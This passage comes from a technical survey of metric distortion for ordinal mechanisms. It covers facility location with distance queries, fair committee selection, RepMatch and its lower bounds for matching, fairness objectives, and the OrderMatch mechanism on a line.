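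Other researchers had assumed that agents care about the sum of their distances to all the open sites. Caragiannis and colleagues report that repeating a single-site rule then gives distortion 3 for every k. The best set under this assumption may consist entirely of sites that suit the majority, so a mechanism never has to identify which minority needs a site of its own.

### Opening more centres than the optimum

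Burkhardt and colleagues study two ways to get a guarantee when each agent uses only the nearest centre. One is to open more than k centres and compare the result with the best solution that uses k. Extra capacity similarly makes serial dictatorship perform well.

For k-centre, the algorithm opens a centre at any agent's home, then repeats one step k − 1 times. In each step, it assigns every agent to the open centre they rank highest, then opens a new centre in each cluster at the home of the member farthest from the existing centre. Rankings are enough because the agent who lives at a centre ranks the farthest member last in the cluster. Each step at most doubles the number of centres, so the algorithm ends with at most 2^(k−1).

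The distortion is 2. In each step, one of the new centres is the agent who was farthest from their nearest centre. If that agent's cluster in the best solution already had a centre, the agent was at most 2R from it, so everyone was already within 2R of a centre. If this never happens, each of the k − 1 steps reaches a new cluster, so all k clusters end up with a centre and everyone is within 2R of one.

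The algorithm opens two centres when k = 2, four when k = 3 and 512 when k = 10. Four centres are enough for each agent in the example of the two pairs to have its own.

This exponential growth is unavoidable. Take two regions with two towns each, and two agents in each town. Every agent ranks their neighbour in the town first, then the agents in the other town of the region, then the other region. Let k be 4, and suppose the distances are as follows:

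- The two regions are far apart.
- One region is a single point, so one centre serves all four of its agents.
- In the other region, the two towns are far apart. One town is a single point and needs one centre.
- In the last town, the two agents live far apart and need one centre each.

Four centres bring every distance to zero. But each of the two agents in the last town must travel far unless their own home is a centre, and any of the eight agents could be in that town. The lists are the same in every case, so a deterministic mechanism with finite distortion must open all eight homes. In general there are 2^(k−1) agents. If a randomised mechanism opens K centres, there is an agent whose home is among them with probability at most K/2^(k−1), so the mechanism needs at least two thirds of 2^(k−1) centres to succeed two times out of three.

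### Extra centres for the total distance

For k-median, the required number of centres also grows with n. Consider k = 2 and groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 agents and so on. Each agent ranks their own group first, then the other groups from largest to smallest. Suppose the group of 1,000 lives at one point, all the larger groups live together at another, and every other distance is 1. The best solution opens one centre at each point, so only the 111 agents in the smaller groups travel. If no centre opens in the group of 1,000, all its members travel, and the total distance is at least 9 times the optimum.

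The same lists are consistent with any other group having the role of the group of 1,000. A mechanism with a distortion below 9 must therefore place a centre in nearly every group, and the number of groups is proportional to log n.

About log n centres are also enough for a constant distortion when k = 2. The algorithm imitates *distance sampling*, a standard method for known distances that opens each new centre at a random agent, with probability proportional to the agent's distance from the nearest open centre. Clusters that still add a lot to the total distance are therefore likely to receive the next centre.

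Without distances, the algorithm opens a facility at the home of a random agent c and divides the other agents into rings by their position in c's ranking. The farthest agent forms the first ring, the next two form the second, the next four the third, and so on. With 1,024 agents there are ten rings. The algorithm then opens facilities at a few random homes in every ring.

An agent in the ring of 64 has at least 63 agents farther from c, because the outer rings have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 members. The agent's distance is therefore at most 1/64 of the total. Distance sampling would choose the agent with probability at most 1/64, and a random draw from the ring does so with probability exactly 1/64. The same argument applies to the other rings, so every agent is at least as likely to become a centre as under distance sampling.

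For larger k, the algorithm repeats the procedure in every cluster, and each repetition multiplies the number of centres by roughly log n. It uses about (log n)^(k−1) centres for constant distortion with constant probability, and about (log n)^k for constant expected distortion. The lower bound for general k is of order 2^k·log n. A second lower bound has exponent k − 1, but its base grows extremely slowly with n. Burkhardt and colleagues conjecture that (log n)^k is the true order.

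### Farthest-first traversal with distance queries

The other way to get a guarantee is to open only k centres and ask for a few exact distances. In the example of the two pairs, two queries are enough, one for each pair.

Gonzalez's 1985 algorithm for k-centre, *farthest-first traversal*, opens a centre at an arbitrary agent's home. It then opens k − 1 more, one at a time, each at the home of the agent farthest from its nearest open centre. By the argument above, its result is within a factor of 2 of the optimum.

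An ordinal mechanism can run this algorithm with few queries. The rankings determine the clusters and the farthest member of each, so the mechanism needs only one query per cluster to find which of these members is farthest overall. Successive rounds have 1, 2, …, k − 1 clusters, so the total is k(k − 1)/2 queries, regardless of the number of agents. The distortion is 2.

Burkhardt and colleagues reduce the number of queries to 2k by accepting a distortion of 4. For an open centre u, let w(u) be the farthest member of its cluster. The algorithm keeps a *query set* Q of open centres and knows the distance from u to w(u) only for the centres in Q. Each round has three steps:

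1. Among the centres in Q, find the centre y with the largest known distance. Open the home of w(y), and remove y from Q.
2. Update the clusters and go through all open centres outside Q, including y and the new one. Skip such a centre u if Q contains a centre p for which w(p) is at least as near to w(u) as to p.
3. If no such p exists, add u to Q and query the distance from u to w(u).

The test in the second step compares two distances from the same agent, w(p), so that agent's ranking answers it without a query.

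The algorithm may miss the farthest agent, because it ignores the centres it has skipped. But the agent it chooses is always at least half as far away. Suppose it skipped u because of p. The agent w(u) belongs to the cluster of u, so it is at least as near to u as to p. Therefore

d(u,w(u)) ≤ d(p,w(u)) ≤ d(p,w(p)) + d(w(p),w(u)) ≤ 2·d(p,w(p)).

Since p is in Q, d(p,w(p)) is at most the largest known distance d(y,w(y)).

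Suppose a new centre falls in a cluster of the best solution that already has one. The two centres are at most 2R apart, so the new one was at most 2R from the nearest centre already open. The farthest agent was at most twice as far from its nearest open centre, which is 4R. If this never happens, all k clusters contain a centre and every agent is within 2R of one. The distortion is therefore at most 4.

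The algorithm makes one query whenever a centre enters Q, and it never has to repeat the query while the centre stays there. For this to hold, w(p) must stay in the cluster of p when p and u are both in Q and the algorithm opens w(u).

- If u entered Q after p, it passed the test against p, so w(p) is nearer to p than to w(u).
- If p entered after u, the test shows that w(u) is nearer to u than to w(p). The algorithm chose u because d(u,w(u)) is at least d(p,w(p)), so the distance between w(p) and w(u) is again larger than d(p,w(p)).

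Each of the k − 1 rounds removes one centre from Q, and at most k centres remain at the end, so fewer than 2k centres ever enter Q.

| Centres allowed (k) | Centres opened without queries, distortion 2 | Queries for distortion 2 | Queries for distortion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 512 | 45 | 20 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 190 | 40 |

For up to five centres, the simpler method is at least as good on both counts. Every algorithm with a finite guarantee needs on the order of k queries. In the example of regions and towns, the mechanism has to find out which half is spread out at each level, and each query rules out only about half of the remaining possibilities. It is not known whether an algorithm can achieve a distortion below 4 with fewer than order k² queries.

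### Queries for the total distance

For k-median, Burkhardt and colleagues achieve constant expected distortion with on the order of k⁴·(log n)⁵ queries. If k is small compared with n, most agents don't have to answer any queries.

The algorithm starts from the k-centre solution with distortion 4. Its total distance is at most 4n·OPT, by the same reasoning as for 2-median, so even an unlucky run cannot do much worse. The algorithm then samples further centres from the rings around the existing ones. One query per ring is enough to estimate the ring's total distance, because the next ring out has half as many members and they are all at least as far away. The algorithm uses these estimates to choose rings roughly in proportion to their total distance, instead of sampling from all of them.

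After enough rounds there are about k²·(log n)² centres, and the agents' total distance to their nearest centres is at most 52·OPT on average. To get down to k centres, the algorithm treats every agent as if they lived at their nearest centre, queries the distances between the centres, and runs a standard k-median algorithm. The distortion is provably below 544. This shows that constant distortion is possible, but the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee for a particular town.

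Pulyassary's master's thesis, *Algorithm Design for Ordinal Settings* (2022), gave the first constant-distortion mechanisms for several centres. One needs a number of queries per agent polynomial in log n, and the other needs on the order of k. Pulyassary and Swamy developed this work for the sum of the ℓ largest distances, an objective that is k-centre when ℓ = 1 and k-median when ℓ = n.

Their first method approximates the whole metric and then runs an ordinary algorithm on it, in two stages.

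1. **A rough estimate of OPT.** Every agent starts as a separate group. In each round, every agent reports the distance to the nearest agent outside their group, and each group joins the nearest other group. The number of groups at least halves each time, so about log n queries per agent are enough. The links that join the groups give an estimate of OPT that is too high by a factor of at most n².
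2. **Distance bands.** The mechanism divides the relevant range of distances into bands, each reaching, say, 10% farther than the last. A binary search on each agent's ranking finds where each band ends. The mechanism then computes any metric that puts every distance in the right band. Every reasonable solution has nearly the same cost under this metric as under the true one.

There are about log n bands, and each search takes about log n queries, so each agent answers order (log n)² queries. Before the second stage, the mechanism can replace the agents with order k representative points. Searching this shorter list takes about log k queries, which reduces the total to order log k·log n per agent.

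The second method, distance sampling with queries, needs a change for k-centre. Suppose 1,000 agents all live 1 apart from one another and one more agent lives 10 away from each of them. The best pair of centres includes the remote agent's home, which makes the largest distance 1. If the first centre is at the home of one of the 1,000, distance sampling opens the remote home next with probability 10/1,009, about 1%, because the 999 short distances add up to far more than the long one.

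Pulyassary and Swamy therefore subtract a threshold from every distance, count negative results as 0, and sample agents in proportion to the results. The threshold is twice the ℓ-th largest distance in the best solution. The mechanism approximates it by trying several values. In the example the threshold is 2, so only the remote agent has a positive result and the mechanism is certain to choose that agent.

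This method can also query the centres instead of the other agents. The mechanism finds the rings around each open centre by binary search on that centre's ranking, then samples from the rings. For k-median this takes on the order of k²·(log n)³ queries in total, fewer than the k⁴·(log n)⁵ of Burkhardt and colleagues. The average number of queries per agent approaches zero as the town grows. The constants are again large, partly because Pulyassary and Swamy did not try to reduce them.

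These query counts may be far from the minimum. The best simple lower bound is of order k + log log n. The second term comes from the example with groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a mechanism has to find one special group among about log n groups, and each query rules out about half of them.

### Opening costs require a question for almost everyone

In facility location, where the town pays to open each site, rankings alone give no bound on the distortion if the prices differ widely. If every site costs the same amount f, the town can open one at each of the n homes. This costs n·f, and any solution costs at least f, so the distortion is at most n.

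One query per agent reduces this to a constant. Burkhardt and colleagues, like Pulyassary before them, use Meyerson's 2001 algorithm, which was designed for agents who arrive one at a time. The mechanism goes through the agents in random order and asks each for the distance d to the nearest open site, which the agent's ranking identifies. It opens a site at the agent's home with probability d/f, or with certainty if d is larger than f. An agent near an open site will probably use it, while a remote group soon gets its own site. The expected cost is at most 4 times the optimum.

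Unlike k-centre, this problem requires a number of queries proportional to n. Suppose 1,000 agents form 100 groups of ten, with enormous distances between the groups, and each site costs 1. A group needs one site if its members all live at the same point, but ten if they live enormously far from one another. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the mechanism must open ten sites as a precaution for any group it hasn't queried.

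If the members of each group all live at one point, the optimum is 100. A mechanism that has queried 50 groups has a cost of 50 for these and 500 for the others, which is 5.5 times the optimum. Achieving a distortion of α takes on the order of n/α queries. With k centres, the limit on the number of sites also limits how many groups can be spread out in this way, so a number of queries that depends mainly on k is enough.

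### Committees with quotas

When the agents are people choosing representatives, the centres form a committee, and an agent's distance to the nearest member measures how poorly the committee represents them. Many committees have quotas. *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (Gadekar, Gionis and colleagues, 2025) divides the agents into groups and requires a minimum number of members from each group on a committee of k. It aims to keep the largest distance from any agent to the nearest member small, and compares the result with the best committee that meets the quotas.

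Suppose there are k groups and each must have one member chosen as a centre. Other quotas reduce to this case if we make copies of the groups. The method first runs farthest-first traversal, ignoring the groups, to choose centres t₁, …, t_k in order. It then replaces some of them with nearby agents from the right groups.

Let R now be the largest distance under the best committee that meets the quotas. Let t₁, …, t_ℓ be the longest initial run of centres that all belong to different clusters of that committee. Each of these centres is within R of the committee member for its cluster, and these committee members come from different groups, so each of the ℓ centres can be matched to a different group that has a member within R. The mechanism replaces each centre with the nearest member of its matched group, and fills the remaining places with anyone from the remaining groups.

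Everyone is within 2R of one of the ℓ centres, because either ℓ = k and every cluster has a centre, or the next centre falls in a cluster that already has one and is at most 2R from it. Each replacement moves a centre by at most R, so the distortion is at most 3.

Since ℓ and R are unknown, the mechanism tries every ℓ and looks for the matching with the shortest moves. Each centre's ranking already identifies the nearest member of every group, so only k² distances need to be queried. With the k(k − 1)/2 queries for the traversal, the total is fewer than 2k².

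To use fewer queries, Gadekar and colleagues start from the traversal with 2k queries, which gives 4R instead of 2R and so a distortion of 5. Querying all k² distances or trying every ℓ would now take too many queries. Let D(ℓ) be the largest distance from any agent to the first ℓ centres, and let λ(ℓ) be the smallest distance that allows a matching of these centres to different groups. As ℓ grows, D(ℓ) can only fall and λ(ℓ) can only rise, so the mechanism can use binary search to find L, the largest ℓ for which 4λ(ℓ) is at most D(ℓ).

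Either L or L + 1 is good enough. Let ℓ* be the unknown correct position, where D(ℓ*) is at most 4R and λ(ℓ*) is at most R.

- If ℓ* is at most L, then D(L) is at most D(ℓ*), and so at most 4R. Since 4λ(L) is at most D(L), λ(L) is at most R.
- If ℓ* is larger than L, then λ(L + 1) is at most λ(ℓ*), and so at most R. Position L + 1 fails the test, so D(L + 1) is less than 4λ(L + 1), and so less than 4R.

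In both cases D + λ is at most 5R. If the test succeeds at every position, the last position works for the same reason, and if it fails at every position, the first one does. To find λ(ℓ), the mechanism repeatedly queries the middle entry of each centre's ordered list of groups, each time using the values to discard about a quarter of the remaining candidates.

The total is on the order of k·(log k)² queries. For a committee of 100, k·(log₂ k)² is about 4,400, compared with 20,000 for 2k². The order notation omits a constant factor, so the saving at that size is uncertain. The method with more queries also has lower distortion.

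## Merging agents into clusters and the logarithmic lower bound, 2023 to 2025

Without the facilities' positions, the guarantees for minimum-cost matching are much weaker than a distortion of 3. Serial dictatorship can produce a matching with 2^n − 1 times the optimal cost. Random serial dictatorship (RSD) has a distortion of at most n on average over its random order. In 2023 Anari and colleagues found RepMatch, a deterministic mechanism with a distortion of order n². They also proved that every mechanism, even a randomised one, has a distortion of at least order log n.

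### RepMatch

If two agents have the same favourite item, the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances to the items they get in the best matching, because each is at least as near to the favourite as to its matched item. RepMatch uses this bound to form clusters of nearby agents, and one member of each cluster, the *representative*, decides for all of them.

1. Every agent starts as a cluster of one and is its own representative.
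2. The representative of a cluster with m members claims the first m items on their own list.
3. While two representatives claim the same item, merge their clusters. One of the two represents the merged cluster and claims as many items as it now has members.
4. When no claims overlap, give each cluster's claimed items to its members in any order.

At the end there are as many claims as agents and no two claims coincide, so every item goes to exactly one agent.

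The choice of representative in step 3 depends on each cluster's *level*, a number that starts at 0. The representative of the cluster with the higher level stays, and the merged cluster keeps that level. If the levels are equal, either representative may stay, and the level rises by one.

In the four-agent cascade, the agents are at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the items are at 2, 4, 8 and −ε. The smallest total distance is 1 + ε, but serial dictatorship can produce a total of 15 + ε.

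| Agent at | Ranking of the items |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −ε, 4, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, −ε, 8 |
| 4 | 4, 2, 8, −ε |
| 8 | 8, 4, 2, −ε |

The agents at 1 and 2 both claim the item at 2, so RepMatch merges them. Both clusters have level 0, and either agent may become the representative.

- The agent at 1 would claim the items at 2 and −ε. Nobody else claims these, so the mechanism stops. The total is 1 + ε or 3 + ε, depending on which of the two agents gets which item.
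- The agent at 2 would claim the items at 2 and 4. The agent at 4 also claims the item at 4 and therefore joins the cluster. The agent at 2 remains the representative, because the cluster now has level 1 and the newcomer has level 0, and claims the items at 2, 4 and −ε. The agent at 8 keeps the item at 8. The total is at most 7 + ε.

Adding agents and items at 16, 32 and so on doesn't change these totals, because each new agent keeps the item at their own position.

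A cascade can still occur when agents choose in parallel. In the *Boston mechanism*, which is common in school choice, agents apply in rounds, and each item permanently accepts one of its applicants. Suppose rejected agents next apply for their favourite free item. Anari and colleagues put t agents and t items at each position 2^t, so that some agent there is still waiting when a rejected agent arrives from the left. If the agent from the left has priority each time, the cascade runs to the end of the line. With 46 agents, the total distance is about 1,000 times the optimum.

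### Why the distortion is at most 2n²

For a cluster S, let OPT(S) be the total distance that its members travel in the best matching, in which agent i gets the item O(i). If S has level ℓ and representative r, every member i satisfies

d(i,r) ≤ 2^ℓ·OPT(S) − d(i,O(i)).

This holds at the start, because a single agent is at distance 0 from itself and OPT(S) is just d(i,O(i)). The subtracted term is useful because, going from r to O(i) by way of i, we get

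d(r,O(i)) ≤ 2^ℓ·OPT(S).

The members' optimal items are all different, so there are as many items within this distance of r as the cluster has members. The items that r claims are the nearest to it, so they are also within this distance.

Now suppose that S merges into a cluster T of the same or a higher level, and that both representatives claim item b. Let ℓ be the level of S and m the level of T. A member i of S can reach the new representative by way of the old one and b:

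d(i,r_T) ≤ d(i,r_S) + d(r_S,b) + d(b,r_T) ≤ 2·2^ℓ·OPT(S) + 2^m·OPT(T) − d(i,O(i)).

The coefficient of OPT(S) has doubled to 2^(ℓ+1). If T has a higher level than S, this coefficient is at most 2^m, so the merged cluster satisfies the invariant without its level rising. If the levels are equal, the merged cluster's level rises by one and the invariant holds again. The members of T keep their representative, so their bound can only get looser.

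A cluster of level ℓ has at least 2^ℓ members, because the level rises only when two clusters of equal level merge. So every member of a cluster S and every claimed item is within |S|·OPT(S) of the representative. Each member therefore travels at most 2·|S|·OPT(S), and the cluster's total is at most 2·|S|²·OPT(S). Summing over the clusters gives at most 2n²·OPT.

*Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* (Hastings and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows that the order n² is tight, using examples on a line where unlucky choices make RepMatch perform this badly. The smallest interesting case has agents at 0, 1, 3 and 3 and items at −1, 1, 3 and 3, and agents break ties to the right. The best matching sends the agent at 0 to the item at −1 and every other agent to an item at its own position, for a total distance of 1.

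The two agents at 3 share a favourite item, so they merge and claim both items there. The agents at 0 and 1 both claim the item at 1 and also merge. If the agent at 1 represents them, the pair claims the item at 1 and one of the items at 3, since the items at −1 and 3 are equally far from this agent. The two clusters now overlap, so they merge. The mechanism may hand out the items in any order, and in the worst order the agents at 3 get the items at −1 and 1 while the other two get the items at 3, for a total distance of 11.

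The general version adds 4 agents and items at 7, then 8 at 15, and so on. The optimum remains 1, but all n agents may end up in a single cluster. Half of them may then travel at least n/2 each, for a total of at least n²/4. Hastings and Ramakrishnan suspect that RepMatch would do better with more careful tie-breaking, because the example needs every tie to be broken unfavourably.

Anari and colleagues showed that turning RSD into a deterministic mechanism with little loss reduces to what they call the thin matching question. *On Thin Perfect Matchings up to Polylogarithmic Factors* has since largely answered that question.

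### A cost at every level of a tree

The example with two agents and two items shows that no deterministic mechanism has distortion below 3. Anari and colleagues proved the first lower bound that grows with the number of agents.

Eight agents form two groups of four, and each group of four splits into two pairs. Each pair, each group of four and the whole group of eight has its own item, which makes seven items. An eighth, the *spare* item, belongs to no group. If this hierarchy is drawn as a binary tree, the agents are the leaves, the groups' items are the inner nodes, and the spare item sits above the root.

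Each pair of agents contains one item, each group of four contains three (its own and one from each of its two pairs), and the group of eight contains seven. Each group therefore has one fewer item than agents, so in any matching at least one member receives an item from outside the group.

Every agent ranks the items inside any group they belong to above all others, followed by the item of the next larger group. Agent 1, for instance, ranks the item of the pair {1, 2} first, then the item of its group of four, the item of the pair {3, 4}, the item of the group of eight, the three items of the other group of four, and finally the spare item. These rankings are consistent with eight different metrics, one for each agent. In agent 1's metric, the other agents and the items are at four points.

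| Point | Agents there | Items there |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | The item of {1, 2} |
| Second | 3, 4 | The items of {3, 4} and of {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| Third | 5, 6, 7, 8 | The items of {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and of all eight |
| Fourth | None | The spare item |

Any two of these points are 2 apart, and agent 1 is at distance 1 from each of them. The metric fits the lists because agent 1 is equally far from every item, and the items at every other agent's own point come first on that agent's list. The best matching gives agent 1 the spare item and every other agent an item at their own point, so OPT is 1.

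Given the matching that a deterministic mechanism returns, we can choose the agent whose metric makes it expensive:

- Someone in the group of eight gets the spare item. Suppose it is one of the agents 5 to 8. We then look at the other four, agents 1 to 4.
- One of these four gets an item from outside their group. Suppose it is agent 3 or 4. We then look at the pair {1, 2}.
- One of this pair gets an item other than the pair's own. Suppose it is agent 2. We then choose the metric for agent 1.

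In this metric, each of the three agents found along the way is at distance 2 from the item they received. Agent 1 always travels 1, so the total is at least 7. If the unlucky agents are elsewhere, we go to the other half at each step and end with a different agent, but the result is the same. With n = 2^k agents there are k steps, so the distortion is at least 2·log₂n + 1.

A randomised mechanism can spread the chance of getting an outside item over a group's members, but on average at least one member of every group still gets one. One half of the group accounts for at least half of this average, and we continue with the other half. Each step then contributes at least 1/2 times the distance of 2, which is 1, and the distortion is at least log₂n + 1.

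For about a million agents, the lower bound for randomised mechanisms is 21, while RSD's upper bound is about a million. The lower bound grows so slowly partly because the construction uses only the distances 0, 1 and 2. Anari and colleagues note that larger distances would restrict the lists more, making it difficult to find many metrics that fit the same lists but have their large distances in different places. By November 2026 nobody had found a better lower bound for mechanisms in general.

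The bound is consistent with the distortion of 3 for facilities whose positions are known. The eight metrics put the items in different places, so a mechanism that knew the items' positions could distinguish many of the metrics. Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that the bound holds even if all distances are measured along the branches of a tree.

### Leaving some agents out

Anari and colleagues also study *near-perfect* matchings, which may leave out a small share of the agents but which they still compare with the best matching of everyone. Their mechanism is truncated RSD, which stops with k agents unmatched and, as mentioned earlier, has an expected cost of at most

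(n − k)/(k + 1)·OPT.

The proof adds up the costs of the single choices. A choice made while j agents are waiting raises their optimum by a factor of at most 1 + 1/j on average, as in the analysis of RSD. Starting from OPT with n agents, these factors multiply to (n + 1)/(j + 1) by the time j agents are waiting. The next choice costs on average at most 1/j of the waiting agents' optimum, and so at most

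(n + 1)/(j(j + 1))·OPT = (n + 1)·(1/j − 1/(j + 1))·OPT.

When we sum this from j = n down to j = k + 1, all terms but the first and last cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 = (n − k)/(k + 1).

With 1,000 pupils, the bound is about 500 if random serial dictatorship (RSD) leaves out one pupil and 90 if it leaves out ten. If it leaves out half, the expected cost is below OPT. For any share ε of pupils left out, the ratio of expected cost to OPT is at most (1 − ε)/ε.

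This bound holds separately for each metric, on average over random orders. Every matching that RSD returns might still be bad for some metric, as long as different matchings are bad for different metrics. Anari and colleagues also find a single near-perfect matching whose distortion is of order (log n)² for all consistent metrics at once.

The mechanism runs the truncated RSD many times, averages the results, and rounds the average to one matching. For any division of the agents and items into two sides, the matching has at most order log n times as many pairs across the division as the average has. By a theorem of Jean Bourgain, any metric is a weighted sum of such divisions, up to a factor of order log n. The two factors multiply to give (log n)². The rounding is random but succeeds with high probability. A deterministic mechanism can find such a matching by exhaustive search, but this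 takes exponential time.

The agents left out of the near-perfect matching still need items. Suppose this matching costs c and some complete matching costs C. Each left-out agent has a route that starts with the item they get in the complete matching. If another agent holds that item in the near-perfect matching, the route continues to that agent, then to that agent's item in the complete matching, and so on until it reaches a free item. The left-out agent takes the free item, and the agents already matched keep theirs. The routes share no steps, so their total length is at most c + C, and the final matching costs at most 2c + C.

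If RepMatch supplies the complete matching, the total distance is at most of order n²·OPT, and all but a small share of the agents together travel at most of order (log n)²·OPT. So the n² in the guarantee comes only from the few agents who were originally left out.

### The longest journey and other measures of fairness

Minimising total distance can leave one person with a very long journey. Hastings and Ramakrishnan give the example of a school assignment that shortens a dozen pupils' journeys by five minutes each and lengthens another pupil's by an hour. They study how well mechanisms minimise the largest distance instead of the total.

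When a town chooses one facility, a site that approximately minimizes the total distance also approximately minimizes the largest distance. Suppose site c has distortion α for the total distance. Let o be the site that minimizes the largest distance, and let R be that distance. With n agents, the total distance to o is at most nR, so the total distance to c is at most α·nR. For each agent i, d(c,o) is at most d(c,i) + d(i,o), and averaging over all agents gives d(c,o) ≤ (α + 1)·R. Every agent is within R of o, and therefore within (α + 2)·R of c. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, prove that the same factor of α + 2 holds for the sum of the k largest distances, for every k.

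In matching, the worst-off agent can do far worse than necessary even when the total distance is within a small factor of the optimum. Suppose 100 pupils live at kilometres 2, 4, …, 200 of a road, with one-place schools at kilometres 3, 5, …, 201. If every pupil goes to the school on the right, each travels 1 kilometre. If instead the pupil at kilometre 2 goes to the school at 201 and everyone else goes to the school on the left, the total rises from 100 to 298 kilometres, less than three times the optimum, but the longest journey is 199 times the optimum. Conversely, if the best matching has one pupil out of 100 travel 1 kilometre and the rest travel nothing, a matching that makes everyone travel 3 kilometres has a largest distance 3 times the optimum and a total 300 times the optimum.

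In general, the two ratios can differ by a factor of order n, so RepMatch's bound of order n² for the total implies only a bound of order n³ for the largest distance. Hastings and Ramakrishnan simplify RepMatch so that the representative of the larger cluster always stays, and prove a distortion of order n^1.58 for the largest distance, where 1.58 is the logarithm of 3 to base 2.

The exponent comes from how the clusters' radius grows as they merge. Let R now be the largest distance in the matching that minimises that distance, and suppose that a cluster's members and their items in that matching are all within w·R of its representative. If two such clusters merge, a member of one can reach the other's representative through its old representative and the shared item, a distance of at most 3w·R. The bound on the radius therefore triples when the cluster size doubles, so with n agents it is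 at most n^1.58·R. Merging a small cluster into a larger one is no worse, because the larger cluster keeps its representative. No agent travels more than twice the radius.

For the total distance, the radius bound only doubles when the cluster size doubles, because each cluster's bound uses the optimal distances of its own members, and these add up when clusters merge. But the total also sums the journeys of all n agents, which brings the distortion to order n². For the sum of the k largest distances, the radius bound doubles with the cluster size until a cluster has k members, then triples with each further doubling. The sum includes k journeys, so the distortion is of order k²·(n/k)^1.58, which is n^1.58 for k = 1 and n² for k = n.

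The mechanism doesn't use k, so a single matching satisfies all these bounds at once, and none of them is above order n². The order-n² bound therefore also holds for every *monotone symmetric norm*, a measure that doesn't depend on which agent bears which cost, never falls when a cost rises, scales with the costs, and is subadditive. These norms include the total distance, the largest distance, and many compromises between them. The bounds are very weak guarantees for a particular town. For 1,000 pupils, the bound on the largest distance is more than 100,000 times the optimum.

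The worst case of this mechanism for the largest distance lies between order n and order n^1.58. The lower bound comes from the line with growing groups, where an agent may have to travel at least n/2 although a largest distance of 1 is possible. Serial dictatorship and the Boston mechanism are as bad for the largest distance as for the total, up to constant factors in the exponent, because one agent travels much of the total distance in their worst cases.

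A much better mechanism may still exist, because Hastings and Ramakrishnan prove only that every deterministic mechanism has a distortion of at least 7 for the largest distance. Their proof again uses eight agents on a binary tree, with slightly different lists. Some agent must get the spare item, and in some metric this agent is at distance 7 from it, although a matching with all distances at most 1 exists.

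Larger trees of this type do not give a lower bound above 7. In the lists they produce, every agent prefers the items in their own half of the tree to those in the other half, and the spare item comes after the item at the top. Hastings and Ramakrishnan show that the distance between any two items is then at most 6 times the optimal largest distance. An agent's distance to any item is at most the distance to their optimal item plus the distance between the two items, so every matching is within 7 times the optimum.

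They conjecture that some deterministic mechanism achieves constant distortion for the largest distance, and suggest a simpler problem as a first step. Suppose we know that a matching exists in which every distance is at most 1. The problem is to use the rankings to find, for each item, one agent within a constant distance of it. If this is impossible, the conjecture is false.

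## Matching on a line, 2025 to 2026

Many of the examples that make matching mechanisms perform badly lie on a line, including those for serial dictatorship and RepMatch. But the logarithmic lower bound for all mechanisms needs a tree, so some other mechanism could still have constant distortion on a line. In 2025, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found one called OrderMatch, which is deterministic, uses only the rankings and has distortion 3 on every line.

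The line was also a natural test because in most metric distortion problems, including choosing a single facility, the best possible distortion on a line is the same as in general metrics or within a small constant of it. A line can also represent opinions, such as positions between the political left and right.

### The best matching follows the order

If a mechanism had the left-to-right order of the agents and of the items, it could find the best matching without any distances by giving the leftmost item to the leftmost agent, the next item to the next agent, and so on.

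The left-to-right matching is optimal because exchanging items between two agents whose assignments cross, so that the agent on the left has the item on the right, never increases the sum or the maximum of their distances. With agents at 0 and 1 and items at 2 and 3, for example, the crossed distances are 3 and 1, and the uncrossed ones are 2 and 2. Repeated exchanges turn any matching into the left-to-right one.

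Because neither the sum nor the larger distance rises, the sum of the k largest distances in the whole matching cannot rise for any k. This sum, the *k-centrum cost*, is the longest single distance when k = 1 and the total distance when k = n. The left-to-right matching therefore minimises the k-centrum cost for every k.

Rankings contain a lot of information about order. The middle of three items on a line is never the farthest from anyone, so an agent's last choice among the three must be at one end. But rankings do not always determine the whole order, so OrderMatch must work even when part of it is unknown.

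### How OrderMatch works

Hastings and Richter (2026), in *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line*, give a simpler way to separate the items that a mechanism can sort from those it cannot. With their definition, OrderMatch runs as follows:

1. Collect all the items that are someone's favourite. Each agent's last choice among these is either the leftmost or the rightmost of them. Call these two items L and R.
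2. Set aside as *outliers* all items that every agent ranks below both L and R.
3. Sort the remaining items along the line.
4. Sort the agents by their favourite items, breaking ties arbitrarily.
5. Match the sorted items to the agents in this order, and give the outliers to the agents who are left over.

The mechanism cannot determine which of L and R is on the left, but reversing both orders gives an equally good matching, so we can call the left one L.

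Once the items are in three groups, step 3 needs only two agents' lists. Every agent ranks the items left of L below L, and the items right of R below R, which identifies those two groups. The rest lie between L and R. If an agent's favourite is L, no other item lies between them and L, so their list gives the items from L rightwards in the correct order. If an agent's favourite is R, their list gives the items left of L in reverse order.

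In the four-agent cascade, the agents are at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the items at −ε, 2, 4 and 8. The favourites are the items at 2, 4 and 8, so L is at 2 and R at 8. The agent at 1 ranks the item at −ε above R, so it is not an outlier. The mechanism recovers the full order of the items. One of the agents at 1 and 2 gets the item at −ε, and the other gets the item at 2. The agents at 4 and 8 get the items at their own positions. The total distance is 1 + ε or 3 + ε, while serial dictatorship can produce 15 + ε.

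Now move the item at −ε to −6. The agent at 1 is 7 away from both this item and R, and we break the tie in R's favor. Everyone now ranks the moved item last, so it is an outlier. The same lists would fit an item at 16, so the mechanism cannot determine which side it is on. The table shows the result if the agent at 1 comes before the agent at 2.

| Agent at | Best matching | Distance | OrderMatch | Distance |
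|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | −6 | 14 |
| Total | | 7 | | 21 |

The cascade now runs to the end, but the total is only 3 times the optimum. An outlier has to be at least as far from every agent as R is, so even the best matching must include a long distance. The ratio stays exactly 3 if we continue the line to 16, 32 and so on, and move the outlier just far enough left that everyone still ranks it last.

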